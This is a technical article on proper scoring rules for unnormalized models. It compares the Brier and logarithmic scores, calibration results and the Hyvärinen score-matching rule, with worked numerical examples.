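# Proper scoring rules that do not require a normalizing constant

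## Forecasts, scoring rules and the normalizing constant

A scoring rule is a function that takes a forecast probability distribution and the actual outcome, and returns a number that grades the forecast. Here the number is a penalty, so lower is better. Some authors use rewards instead and reverse every inequality, as Gneiting and Raftery do in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to compare weather forecasters. Statisticians now also use them to fit models, by choosing the model with the lowest average penalty on the data.

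Models are usually fitted with the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. This score requires probabilities that sum to one, but many models in physics, statistics and machine learning give each possible outcome only a relative weight. Turning these weights into probabilities requires dividing them by their total, the normalizing constant, which can take far too much computation to find. Several scoring rules do not need this constant. The guarantees they can offer matter most for a large world model, meaning a model of which states of some environment are likely, when outsiders can inspect only its relative weights.

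### The Brier score and the cost of shading

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters were "hedging" and "playing the system": they often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He proposed a penalty that gives them no reason to. For a yes-or-no event, let q be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (q − y)². (Brier himself added up the squares for both answers, yes and no, which doubles every figure.)

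Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7. If she reports 0.7, rain costs her 0.09 and a dry day costs her 0.49, so she expects to pay 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Shading the report in either direction costs more:

| Report | Penalty if rain | Penalty if dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
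| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Claiming certainty is the worst of these choices, although it is the only one that can score a perfect zero. Other sensible-looking penalties can reward exaggeration. Under the plain distance |q − y|, the same forecaster's expected penalty is 0.42 if she reports honestly and 0.30 if she claims certainty.

Let S(Q, x) be the penalty on forecast Q when the outcome is x, and let S(Q; P) be its average when outcomes follow the distribution P. A rule is proper if S(P; P) ≤ S(Q; P) for every P and Q in a stated class of distributions, and strictly proper if equality holds only when Q = P. The class matters because a rule can be proper for smooth densities but not for a wider class. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) that the misclassification rate, which counts a forecast as wrong when it lies on the wrong side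 of one half, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has the same expected penalty under this rule whether they report 0.7 or 0.99.

### Entropy and excess score

If the true probability of rain is p, the expected Brier penalty of a report q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. It is the expected penalty for a forecaster who knows p and reports it, and it remains because the weather is uncertain. Statisticians call it the entropy of the true distribution. The term (q − p)² is the additional expected penalty for reporting q instead of p. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call it the excess score; it is also called the divergence. In the table above, the entropy is 0.21, and a report of 0.9 has an excess score of 0.04.

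For every proper rule with finite entropy, the expected score S(Q; P) of a forecast Q under the true distribution P is the sum of the entropy, S(P; P), and the excess score, S(Q; P) − S(P; P). A rule is proper if the excess score is never negative, and strictly proper if it is also zero only when Q = P. Rules differ in how they measure the distance from Q to P. The Brier score uses the squared difference between two probabilities, and later rules use quantities that are much harder to interpret.

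An average penalty combines the excess score with the entropy, so a checker can't observe the excess score directly. An average Brier score of 0.21 could come from correctly forecasting a 70 percent chance, or from forecasting 54 percent for events that always happen. If two forecasters face the same occasions, the entropy is the same for both, so the difference between their average penalties estimates the difference between their excess scores. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing averages from different sets of occasions, because some places and seasons are easier to predict than others.

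### Densities, energy functions and Z

For a quantity such as temperature, a forecaster states a density: a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of that interval, with a total area of one. An unnormalized model supplies the curve only up to an unknown constant factor. Take the weight exp(−x⁴) for a single real number x. Its energy function, the negative logarithm of the weight, is E(x) = x⁴, so low energy means a more plausible outcome. The density is

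p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

Comparing the density at two points requires only their energies. The density at 0 is e, or about 2.7, times the density at 1, and almost nine million times the density at 2. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that adding a constant to all energies multiplies the weights and Z by the same factor, so the density does not change.

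Absolute quantities, such as the density at 0 or the probability that x exceeds 1, require Z. For this model, a computer can quickly find Z by adding up the area under the curve. Z is about 1.813, the density at 0 is about 0.55, and the probability that x exceeds 1 is about 3.4 percent.

People accept an unknown normalizing constant because it lets them use almost any function as an energy, including a large neural network. Models with a computable constant are limited to special forms. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, describe this flexibility as the attraction of the approach and the unknown constant as its main difficulty.

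Computing the normalizing constant numerically gets harder as the number of variables grows. A grid of 100 points is enough for one variable, but the same spacing takes 10,000 points for two variables and 10²⁰ for ten. *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) calls the numerical integral practically impossible for almost any number of dimensions above two, though that threshold is too low for many smooth problems.

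Z can be easy to compute even in high dimensions if the variables don't interact. If n variables have the joint weight exp(−x₁⁴ − … − xₙ⁴), the integral splits into n copies of the one-variable integral, and Z is 1.813ⁿ. It no longer splits this way when the variables interact. In *Provable benefits of score matching*, Pabbaraju, Rohatgi and colleagues (2023) studied closely related models, with x⁸ in place of x⁴ and added polynomial terms that couple the variables. They showed how to encode 3-SAT in the energy. This logic puzzle asks for true-or-false settings that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". With true coded as 1 and false as −1, that condition becomes the energy term (a − 1)²(b − 1)²(c + 1)², which is zero if the condition holds and positive if it fails. Another term, (1 − x²)² for each variable, favors values near 1 and −1. When these terms are large enough,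 nearly all the weight of a solvable puzzle lies close to its solutions, so an efficient method for approximating log Z could be used to find a solution. Since 3-SAT is NP-hard, meaning that experts expect no efficient method for all cases, approximating log Z for this family is NP-hard too.

The normalizing constant Z can also be hard to compute when outcomes are discrete. For a model of n yes-or-no variables, it is a sum of 2ⁿ weights. For an Ising model, in which such variables interact in pairs, *Going deep, reaching further* (2026) proves that computing Z is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a puzzle like the one above.

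These are worst cases, and in practice researchers estimate Z. Importance sampling draws outcomes from a distribution that is easy to handle and averages the ratio of the model's weight to the density of each draw. The estimate becomes erratic when few draws land where the model's weight is concentrated, which is common in high dimensions or when the weight has several separate peaks. Annealing methods approach the difficult distribution through a series of intermediate ones. *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation* (Guo, Tao and Chen, 2025) proves a bound on the number of computing steps for one such method, annealed importance sampling, without assuming the single-peaked shape that earlier proofs relied on. The bound rises with the dimension and with 1/ε⁴, where ε is the relative error in Z, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 16. It also rises with the square of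 the action, which measures how far probability has to move along the chosen path of distributions, and the paper shows that the standard path can make the action very large. Estimating Z is therefore sometimes practical, but this cannot be guaranteed in advance.

Leaving Z out of the logarithmic score does not work either. The penalty would then be the outcome's energy alone, and a forecaster who multiplied every weight by 1,000 would cut her penalty by log 1,000, about 6.9, every time without changing any of her probabilities. Model fitting fails in the same way. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) works through the example of a bell curve with weight exp(−x²/2σ²). Without the constant, the fit to any data keeps improving as the width σ grows without limit. Only the term from Z, which rises with σ, keeps the estimate finite.

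### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on 70 percent of the days for which she gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Brier's paper includes such a check for a series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the probability at 80 percent or more.

A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. In Brier's worked example, three of ten days are wet. A forecaster who said 0.3 every day would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts separated wet days from dry ones fairly well and scored better, at 0.19. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly describe the aim of forecasting as producing the sharpest (most concentrated) distributions that are still calibrated.

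For real-valued outcomes, the strongest version of calibration is auto-calibration, which requires that whenever the forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, give an example of two very different forecasters who are both auto-calibrated. Each day has its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is normally distributed around that mean with variance 1. One forecaster knows the day's mean and reports a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. The other knows nothing about the day and always reports a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.

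Practitioners more often test a weaker property called probabilistic calibration. It requires the outcome to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile 10 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. According to *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025), forecasts that meet stronger versions of calibration generally also do better under proper scoring rules. All of these checks compare frequencies with areas under the forecast density, which an unnormalized model does not provide.

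### "Score" and "energy"

The word "score" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. It normally means the penalty that a scoring rule assigns, but Hyvärinen and much of machine learning also use it for the derivative of the log density with respect to the outcome, as in "score matching" and "score-based" models. Calling this derivative the log-density gradient avoids confusion. For a density proportional to exp(−x⁴), the log-density gradient is −4x³. The normalizing constant Z drops out because log Z doesn't depend on x, so its derivative is zero.

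An energy function is the negative logarithm of an unnormalized density. The energy score is a scoring rule computed from distances between forecast samples and the outcome, without an energy function. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace its name to its formula's resemblance to the potential energy of forces in physics.

### What to demand of a rule

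Suppose a forecaster publishes an energy function that anyone can evaluate, and a checker who does not trust her wants to hold her accountable for it. A scoring rule that works for both of them must meet three requirements.

1. Honesty is optimal in expectation. The rule is proper, and preferably strictly proper, for the kind of distribution at issue.
2. The checker can compute the penalty from what the forecaster discloses. An energy function yields differences and derivatives of energies, and sometimes samples as well. It does not yield Z, and taking the forecaster's word for Z is unsafe, because understating it lowers her logarithmic penalty on every outcome.
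3. A small excess score implies accurate probabilities for events. People act on the chance that a river will top its bank, and a good grade is of little use to them if that chance can still be badly wrong.

For a single yes-or-no event, the Brier score meets all of these demands. The checker needs only the stated probability q and the outcome y, and an excess score of 0.0001 means q is off by exactly 0.01. For an unnormalized density in many dimensions, the demands conflict, and researchers disagree about which to relax.

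Defenders of the logarithmic score hold that the purpose of a forecast is to give probabilities, and that a forecaster should compute the normalizing constant Z or choose a model for which it is known. Hyvärinen would instead score derivatives of the log density, which do not depend on Z. Dawid and Musio describe a family of local rules that also avoid Z and depend on the forecast only at the outcome and immediately around it. Gneiting and Raftery's energy score uses samples from the forecast and needs no density. Another approach treats the constant as one more unknown to estimate. Its best-known method, noise-contrastive estimation, trains the model to distinguish real data from artificial noise. *Hitchhiker's guide on the relation of Energy-Based Models with other generative models* (2024) contrasts this method with score matching, which cannot identify the constant even in principle.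 Waghmare and Ziegel would choose a scoring rule based on the application, since proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

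## The case for the logarithmic score

With more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only smooth proper rule whose penalty depends just on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Statisticians usually call this Bernardo's theorem. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) used it to show that choosing an experiment to maximize expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility. Defenders of the score add that if a forecast's expected penalty is close to the minimum, its probabilities are accurate for every event, however many outcomes there are. In return for this guarantee, they accept having to compute the normalizing constant Z.

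### Bernardo's theorem

McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a short proof and credits it to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who published it in 1966. Take three outcomes with true probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. A forecaster reports q₁, q₂ and q₃, and pays f(q) if an outcome to which she gave probability q occurs. Since her reports sum to one, her expected penalty is

p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(1 − q₁ − q₂).

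If the rule is proper, honest reporting minimizes this expression, so its slope with respect to q₁ is zero when every q equals the corresponding p. That gives p₁f′(p₁) = p₃f′(p₃) for every pair of positive probabilities whose sum is below one. Now take any two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and a positive number z small enough that x + z and y + z are both below one. Then xf′(x) = zf′(z) = yf′(y), so xf′(x) has the same value everywhere. Call that value −λ. Then f′(x) = −λ/x, so f(x) = a − λ log x for some constant a. Strict propriety requires λ to be positive. *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) lets a differ between outcomes, since a term that depends only on the outcome does not affect which report is best.

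With two outcomes, the argument yields only pf′(p) = (1 − p)f′(1 − p), which many functions satisfy. One is the Brier penalty f(x) = (1 − x)², for which both sides equal −2p(1 − p). McCutcheon also shows that the theorem does not need to assume smoothness, because with three or more outcomes, any strictly decreasing f that makes honesty the unique best report must be differentiable. For densities on the real line, *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) describes the logarithmic score as essentially the only proper rule that depends only on the density at the outcome.

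McCutcheon argues that a scoring rule should ignore the probabilities a forecast gave to outcomes that did not occur. In his example, someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both put the chance of heads at 70 percent, but Amy thinks the die has a one-in-three chance of showing a six, and Beatrice thinks the chance is one half. The coin lands heads. On Brier's original scale, Amy's penalty is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, although nobody rolled the die. Under the logarithmic score, both receive a penalty of −ln 0.7, or about 0.36.

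A defender of the Brier score can reply that if Amy is right about the die, her average penalty over many rounds will still be lower than Beatrice's. The example therefore concerns fairness on a single occasion, and the Brier score remains proper. McCutcheon's other argument is harder to answer. By Bayes' rule, data favor whichever model gave them the higher probability, and only a rule that depends on this probability alone can always rank models in the same order as Bayes' rule does. For the same reason, fitting a model with the logarithmic score is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation, which Waghmare and Ziegel call the most popular method for estimating distributions.

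### Why the score still needs Z

A rule that depends only on the probability of the actual outcome might seem ideal for an unnormalized model. But the proof above uses the fact that raising q₁ lowers q₃, and raw weights are under no such constraint. Dawid and colleagues make the dependence on Z explicit by writing the score in terms of weights. If outcome x has weight w(x), the penalty is

−log w(x) + log Z, where Z is the sum of all the weights.

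For weights of 2, 1 and 1, the penalty when the first outcome occurs is −ln 2 + ln 4, or 0.69. Changing the third weight from 1 to 5 raises the penalty to 1.39, although the first outcome's weight is still 2.

Any useful scoring rule that uses only the weight at the outcome needs the normalizing constant Z. Without Z, the penalty would have to stay the same when every weight is multiplied by a constant. A penalty that depends on a single weight would then be the same for every weight, so it could not distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. A rule that avoids Z must therefore use information from elsewhere in the forecast, though the outcome's immediate neighborhood can be enough, as in rules based on derivatives.

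### From excess score to event probabilities

The excess of the logarithmic score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the forecast Q to the true distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

with an integral in place of the sum for densities. It is never negative, because log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, and it is zero only when Q = P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit; one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the chance of rain is 70 percent and the forecaster reports 90 percent, her excess is 0.154 nats.

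Pinsker's inequality turns this number into a guarantee about events. For any event A,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2).

If the excess is 0.02 nats, the forecast's probability for any event is therefore off by at most 0.1, whether there are three outcomes or a trillion. To prove the bound, first note that merging outcomes into larger groups never increases the divergence, so the excess for the whole forecast is at least the excess for the yes-or-no question of whether A happens. Second, for a yes-or-no question with true probability p, the excess grows at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) as the report q rises above p. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, this rate is at least 4(q − p), and integrating from p to q gives an excess of at least 2(q − p)². The same argument works for reports below p. Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner, in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, call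 a rule "strongly proper" when its excess is always at least a fixed positive multiple of the squared distance between forecast and truth.

The Brier score has no comparable guarantee when there are many outcomes. Suppose there are 10,000 outcomes, of which only half can occur, each with probability 0.0002. A forecaster spreads her probability evenly over all 10,000. Each of her probabilities is off by 0.0001, so her excess Brier score is 10,000 × 0.0001² = 0.0001, which looks excellent even though she gives a probability of one half to outcomes that never occur. Her excess logarithmic score is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which makes the error visible.

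Pinsker's bound is loose for rare events, and a bound of 0.1 on the error is useless for a flood with a 1 percent chance. The divergence itself gives a tighter bound. If the excess is 0.02 nats and the forecaster put the chance of a flood at 0.1 percent, the true chance is at most about 1.2 percent. That could still be twelve times her forecast, so anyone who relies on the forecast for rare disasters needs a much smaller excess.

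The bound also limits the expected loss from acting on a forecast. Suppose a person's best and worst possible losses differ by 1,000 dollars, and she takes the action that looks best under Q. Her expected loss exceeds that of someone who knows P by at most 2 × 1,000 dollars times the largest error in Q's probability for any event. For an excess score of 0.02 nats, this limit is 200 dollars.

### Scoring a sequence one step at a time

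The probability of a sequence is the product of the conditional probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns products into sums. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty for a whole sequence is therefore the sum of her penalties for each step, given what came before. McCutcheon's example is a knockout tournament with 64 competitors, which has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible sets of results, far too many to list. The forecaster only needs to state a probability for each match once its players are known, and the 63 penalties add up to the penalty for the complete set of results.

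Brier penalties do not add up in this way. Suppose it rains in both New York and Tokyo, and two forecasters treat the cities as independent. Ann gives rain a probability of one half in each city. Ben gives it one third in New York and four fifths in Tokyo.

| Method | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, cities scored separately and added | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Brier, four joint outcomes | 0.75 | 0.84 |
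| Logarithmic, either way | 1.39 | 1.32 |

The Brier score ranks Ben higher if the checker scores the cities separately, but ranks Ann higher if the checker scores the joint outcome. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking either way.

Additivity also makes it possible to avoid computing a normalizing constant over all possible outcomes. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log loss of a text is the sum of the log losses of its tokens (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, but scoring one of them takes only 100 sums of 50,000 weights each. However, the modeler must choose an order for the variables and supply normalized probabilities at every step, which an arbitrary energy function for the whole sequence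 does not provide.

Excess scores also add up over a sequence, so the guarantee is useful for a long forecast only if the average excess per step is very small. Over 100 steps, an average excess of 0.0002 nats per step totals 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the forecast probability of any event that depends on the whole sequence is then within 0.1 of the true probability. An average excess of 0.02 nats per step totals 2 nats, and the inequality then bounds the error only by 1, which is true of any forecast.

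### A bound on other losses

A forecaster often does not know how other people will grade or use her probabilities. For yes-or-no outcomes, Painsky and Wornell (2018) prove in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* that, under mild regularity conditions, a small logarithmic excess implies a small excess under every smooth, strictly proper rule whose penalties are convex in the stated probability. The excess under such a rule is at most a constant C times the logarithmic excess, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and C depends on the rule but not on p or q.

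For every smooth proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome, the excess expected loss from reporting q when the true probability is p changes at the rate (q − p)w(q) as q moves, where the weight function w identifies the rule. For the logarithmic score, w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), which becomes very large near 0 and 1. Convexity prevents any other rule's weight from growing faster than a constant multiple of this. The Brier score has w(q) = 2 everywhere, so its excess is never more than half the logarithmic excess.

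The convexity requirement excludes the proper rule that corresponds to boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers. When the event happens, this rule's penalty is 2√((1 − q)/q), which isn't convex. As q approaches zero, the penalty grows much faster than −log q, so no multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence bounds its excess. Painsky and Wornell also note a drawback of universality, which is that near the truth, the logarithmic excess can shrink more slowly than the excesses it bounds.

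### Low log loss and calibration

All these guarantees concern the excess, but a checker observes only the average penalty, which includes the unknown entropy. For discrete outcomes the entropy is never negative, so the excess is at most the expected penalty. A forecaster with an expected log loss of 0.02 nats, for example, must have every event probability correct to within 0.1. But few quantities that people forecast are predictable enough to allow so low a loss. For densities this bound fails because the entropy can be negative. A uniform distribution on an interval of width 0.01, for instance, has an entropy of −4.6 nats.

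A lower log loss does not imply better calibration either. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) cite the user guide of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, for the belief that logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it minimizes log loss. They show with a counterexample that this can fail. Half the cases are negative, with a feature x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss gives about 67 percent at x = 0.5, where the true probability is 50 percent.

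| Forecast | Expected log loss (nats) | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0.69 | Yes |
| Best logistic curve | 0.42 | No |
| True probabilities | 0.35 | Yes |

Błasiok and colleagues then prove when minimizing a proper loss does give calibration. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when no fixed function applied to her probabilities would lower her expected loss. For example, if it rains on 60 percent of the days when she says 70 percent, replacing each 70 with 60 lowers her expected loss under any strictly proper rule. No other single number would lower it if it rained on 70 percent of those days.

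They also prove a version for approximate calibration, which allows only limited relabelings. For log loss, the relabeling adjusts the log odds, log(q/(1 − q)), by at most 4, and the adjustment cannot change faster than the log odds themselves. If no such relabeling lowers the average loss by more than g nats, then the smooth calibration error is at most √(g/2). This error is the largest possible average of (y − q)η(q), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and η is any function that stays between −1 and 1 and changes no faster than q. For example, if no allowed relabeling lowers the loss by more than 0.02 nats, the calibration error is at most 0.1. Both losses are measured on the same outcomes, so the entropy cancels when they are subtracted. A checker can therefore look for miscalibration by trying to improve the forecast, provided that she has normalized probabilities to relabel.

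This result suggests why some models are calibrated and others are not. A deep network can carry out a gentle relabeling with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one should have little to gain from further relabeling. Logistic regression cannot do this. The argument for deep networks is a heuristic, and it requires that relabeling not reduce the loss further on either the training data or new data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated because they fitted small training sets too closely.

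Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea on language models in more than 650 evaluations. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common one as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Many models with further tuning were overconfident. In one family of models, further training with log loss on example answers did little harm to calibration, but Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favor the preferred answer in each pair and does not use a proper loss, damaged it considerably.

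Step-by-step reasoning also broke calibration on mathematics problems. The theory predicts this, because it expects calibration only when a model can estimate the distribution of its own final answers before it starts writing. On grade-school problems, the base models' most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up a much smaller share of the 50 samples than that accuracy would justify. Log loss on tokens can therefore lead to calibrated answers, but only under conditions that cannot be checked from the loss alone.

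### Rare outcomes and small samples

The penalty −log q has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, and her average stays infinite however well she forecasts afterward. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that this makes the mistake "an unforgivable sin". He also complained that the score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, such as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, when there is usually no good theoretical reason to prefer one to the other.

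McCutcheon answers that an infinite penalty is fair for calling an outcome impossible, and that the penalty is tolerable for any stated probability above zero. If an outcome given a probability of one in a trillion occurs, the penalty is about 40 bits, or 28 nats. If an outcome has a true probability of 10⁻⁵ and the forecaster says 10⁻¹⁰, her expected penalty is only about 0.0001 nats higher than if she had reported the true probability. This is a good answer for expected penalties, but a checker only has an average over a limited sample.

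Haghtalab and colleagues show how far off that average can be. Suppose N outcomes are equally likely, and a forecaster spreads her probability evenly over all but one of them. The probability she gives to any event is within 1/N of the true one, yet her expected log loss is infinite. A sample much smaller than N will probably not include the missing outcome, and her average loss is then log(N − 1), slightly lower than the log N that the true distribution would get. If she gives the outcome a tiny probability instead of zero, her expected loss is finite, but it can still exceed the observed average by an arbitrarily large amount.

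Comparing the forecast with the true distribution is much more reliable. If the forecast's probability for some event is off by at least d, the true distribution will have the lower average log loss with probability at least 1 − δ after 2 ln(1/δ)/d² independent observations. For an error of 0.1 and 99 percent confidence, that is about 920 observations, however many outcomes there are. But this comparison has little practical use, because a checker who already had the true distribution would not need the forecast.

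To make the average itself reliable, Haghtalab and colleagues consider only forecasts that are calibrated in a sense suited to a single distribution over many outcomes: the outcomes given the same probability t must have true probabilities that average t. Such a forecast can differ from the true distribution only by replacing the true probabilities within a group of outcomes with their average. Since each group has at most N members, the forecast gives every outcome at least 1/N of its true probability, which rules out the example of the missing outcome. The number of observations needed for a reliable average then grows only with the square of log N, apart from smaller factors.

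The same restriction to calibrated forecasts removes the logarithmic score's special status. Bernardo's theorem assumes that a forecaster may report any distribution. Among calibrated forecasts, many other penalties that depend only on the probability of the actual outcome are strictly proper. One such penalty is −q, where q is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If two outcomes have true probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, a forecaster who may report any distribution minimizes the expected penalty by claiming that the likelier outcome is certain. But the only calibrated forecasts are the truth and an even split, and the truth has the lower expected penalty.

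Haghtalab and colleagues see a use for this freedom when a simple model cannot fit all the data. They fitted a model based on three-letter sequences to English words mixed with 12 percent French and German ones. Minimizing log loss made the model less accurate on common English words because it also had to fit the foreign ones. A model that did better on the gentler penalty log log(1/q) fitted the common words better, although its log loss was worse (12.26 against 11.25).

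Calibration is a strong condition to impose on a forecaster whom the checker does not trust. To test it, the checker would have to group the outcomes that the forecast treats as equally likely, then compare each group's total forecast probability with how often outcomes in that group occur. The checker can identify the groups from an energy function, but needs the normalizing constant Z to compute their total probabilities.

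## The case for the Hyvärinen score and other local rules

A scoring rule can avoid the normalizing constant Z by using the gradient of the log-density, which does not depend on Z. In 2005, Hyvärinen used this fact to develop score matching, a method for fitting unnormalized models. Parry and colleagues credit Dawid and Lauritzen with showing, in the same year, that his formula is a proper scoring rule. A checker can compute the score from derivatives of the energy function at the outcome, so the forecaster never has to state Z.

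### From the Fisher divergence to a penalty

Take a single real-valued outcome with true density p and forecast density q. Let g_p and g_q be their log-density gradients, so that g_p = (log p)′ = p′/p. The Fisher divergence is the average squared difference between the two:

F = ∫ p(x) (g_q(x) − g_p(x))² dx.

If both densities are positive everywhere, F is zero only when the forecast is right. Equal gradients mean that log p and log q differ by a constant, and that constant is zero because both densities integrate to one.

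A checker cannot compute F directly, because she does not know g_p. Hyvärinen's derivation removes it. Expanding the square, half the Fisher divergence is

½∫ p g_q² dx − ∫ p g_p g_q dx + ½∫ p g_p² dx.

The checker can estimate the first integral by averaging g_q² over the observed outcomes, and the last integral does not depend on the forecast. Only the middle one combines the forecast with the unknown gradient. Since g_p = p′/p, the product p g_p is just p′, and integration by parts moves the derivative from p to g_q:

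−∫ p′ g_q dx = −[p g_q] + ∫ p g_q′ dx.

The bracket is the boundary term, the value of p g_q at the far right minus its value at the far left. It vanishes if p falls to zero fast enough in both directions. What remains is the average of g_q′, which the checker can also estimate from outcomes. Half the Fisher divergence therefore equals the average of g_q′ + ½g_q², plus a term that depends only on the truth. The part inside the average is the Hyvärinen score:

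S(Q, x) = (log q)″(x) + ½((log q)′(x))².

The Hyvärinen score's excess is half the Fisher divergence, so honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty. The score's entropy is minus half the average of g_p², where g_p is the derivative of the log density, so a good forecaster's average penalty is below zero.

With several variables, the same steps apply to each variable in turn, and the results add up to

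S(Q, x) = Δ log q(x) + ½|∇ log q(x)|².

Here ∇ log q is the vector of first derivatives, and the Laplacian Δ log q is the sum of the second derivatives, one for each variable. For a model with energy function E, log q = −E − log Z. The constant log Z drops out, and the penalty becomes

S(Q, x) = −ΔE(x) + ½|∇E(x)|².

The squared gradient alone would favor a completely flat density, the same failure that comes from leaving Z out of the logarithmic score. Hyvärinen explains that the second-derivative term acts as a kind of normalization. This term is negative where the log density curves downward, and more negative at sharper peaks. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is (x − μ)²/(2σ⁴) − 1/σ². Widening the forecast shrinks both the first term, which penalizes a miss, and the second, which rewards sharpness. If the mean is right, the expected penalty is lowest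 when σ is also right.

### A worked example

Consider the weight exp(−θx⁴), where a larger θ concentrates the outcomes more tightly around zero. The first derivative of the log density is −4θx³ and the second is −12θx², so the penalty is

S = −12θx² + 8θ²x⁶.

To estimate θ from a set of observed outcomes, add up the penalties and set the derivative with respect to θ to zero. This gives −12Σx² + 16θΣx⁶ = 0, and therefore

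θ = 3Σx² / (4Σx⁶).

For the three outcomes 0.5, −0.8 and 1, Σx² is 1.89 and Σx⁶ is about 1.28, so the estimate is about 1.11, calculated without an integral.

Penalties for single outcomes can look strange. The table gives them for θ = 1, along with the logarithmic penalties, which use Z = 1.813.

| Outcome x | Hyvärinen score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | −2.9 | 0.66 |
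| 1 | −4 | 1.59 |
| 1.5 | 64 | 5.66 |
| 2 | 464 | 16.59 |

The most probable outcome, 0, receives a larger penalty than the less probable outcome 1, because this density is very flat at its peak and the score rewards curvature. A single Hyvärinen penalty therefore does not measure how plausible the forecast made the outcome. The expected penalty is still lowest for an honest forecast. If the true value of θ is 1, an honest forecaster expects a penalty of −2.03, and reporting any other value θ raises the expected penalty by 2.03(θ − 1)².

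Since Z is easy to find for this model, maximum likelihood estimation is also possible, and gives the estimate n/(4Σx⁴) for n outcomes. In large samples its variance is about 4θ²/n, against 5.84θ²/n for score matching, so score matching needs about 46 percent more data for the same precision. A defender of the logarithmic score can object that score matching uses Σx² and Σx⁶, even though Σx⁴ contains all the information in the data about θ. Parry and colleagues accept a similar point for a related family of models, where an estimate based on the statistic containing all the information would be better in principle but usually requires computing a difficult integral.

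How much precision score matching loses compared with maximum likelihood depends on the model. For normal distributions, Hyvärinen showed that the two methods give identical estimates from any sample. He also compared them by simulation on a four-variable model with a known normalizing constant, using samples of 500 to 16,000. Score matching had slightly larger errors when the data came from the model, and slightly smaller errors when they came from a somewhat different distribution.

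Score matching can give an explicit estimate when maximum likelihood does not, as Parry and colleagues show with a model of selective observation. Suppose a quantity is normally distributed with unknown mean θ and variance 1, but an instrument records a value x only with probability k(x). The density of the recorded values has a normalizing constant that depends on θ in a complicated way, and maximum likelihood typically gives no explicit formula for estimating θ. Score matching estimates θ by the average of x − κ′(x) over the recorded values, where κ = log k. If the instrument tends to miss low values, for instance with k(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the formula corrects for this by subtracting 1/(1 + eˣ) from each recorded value.

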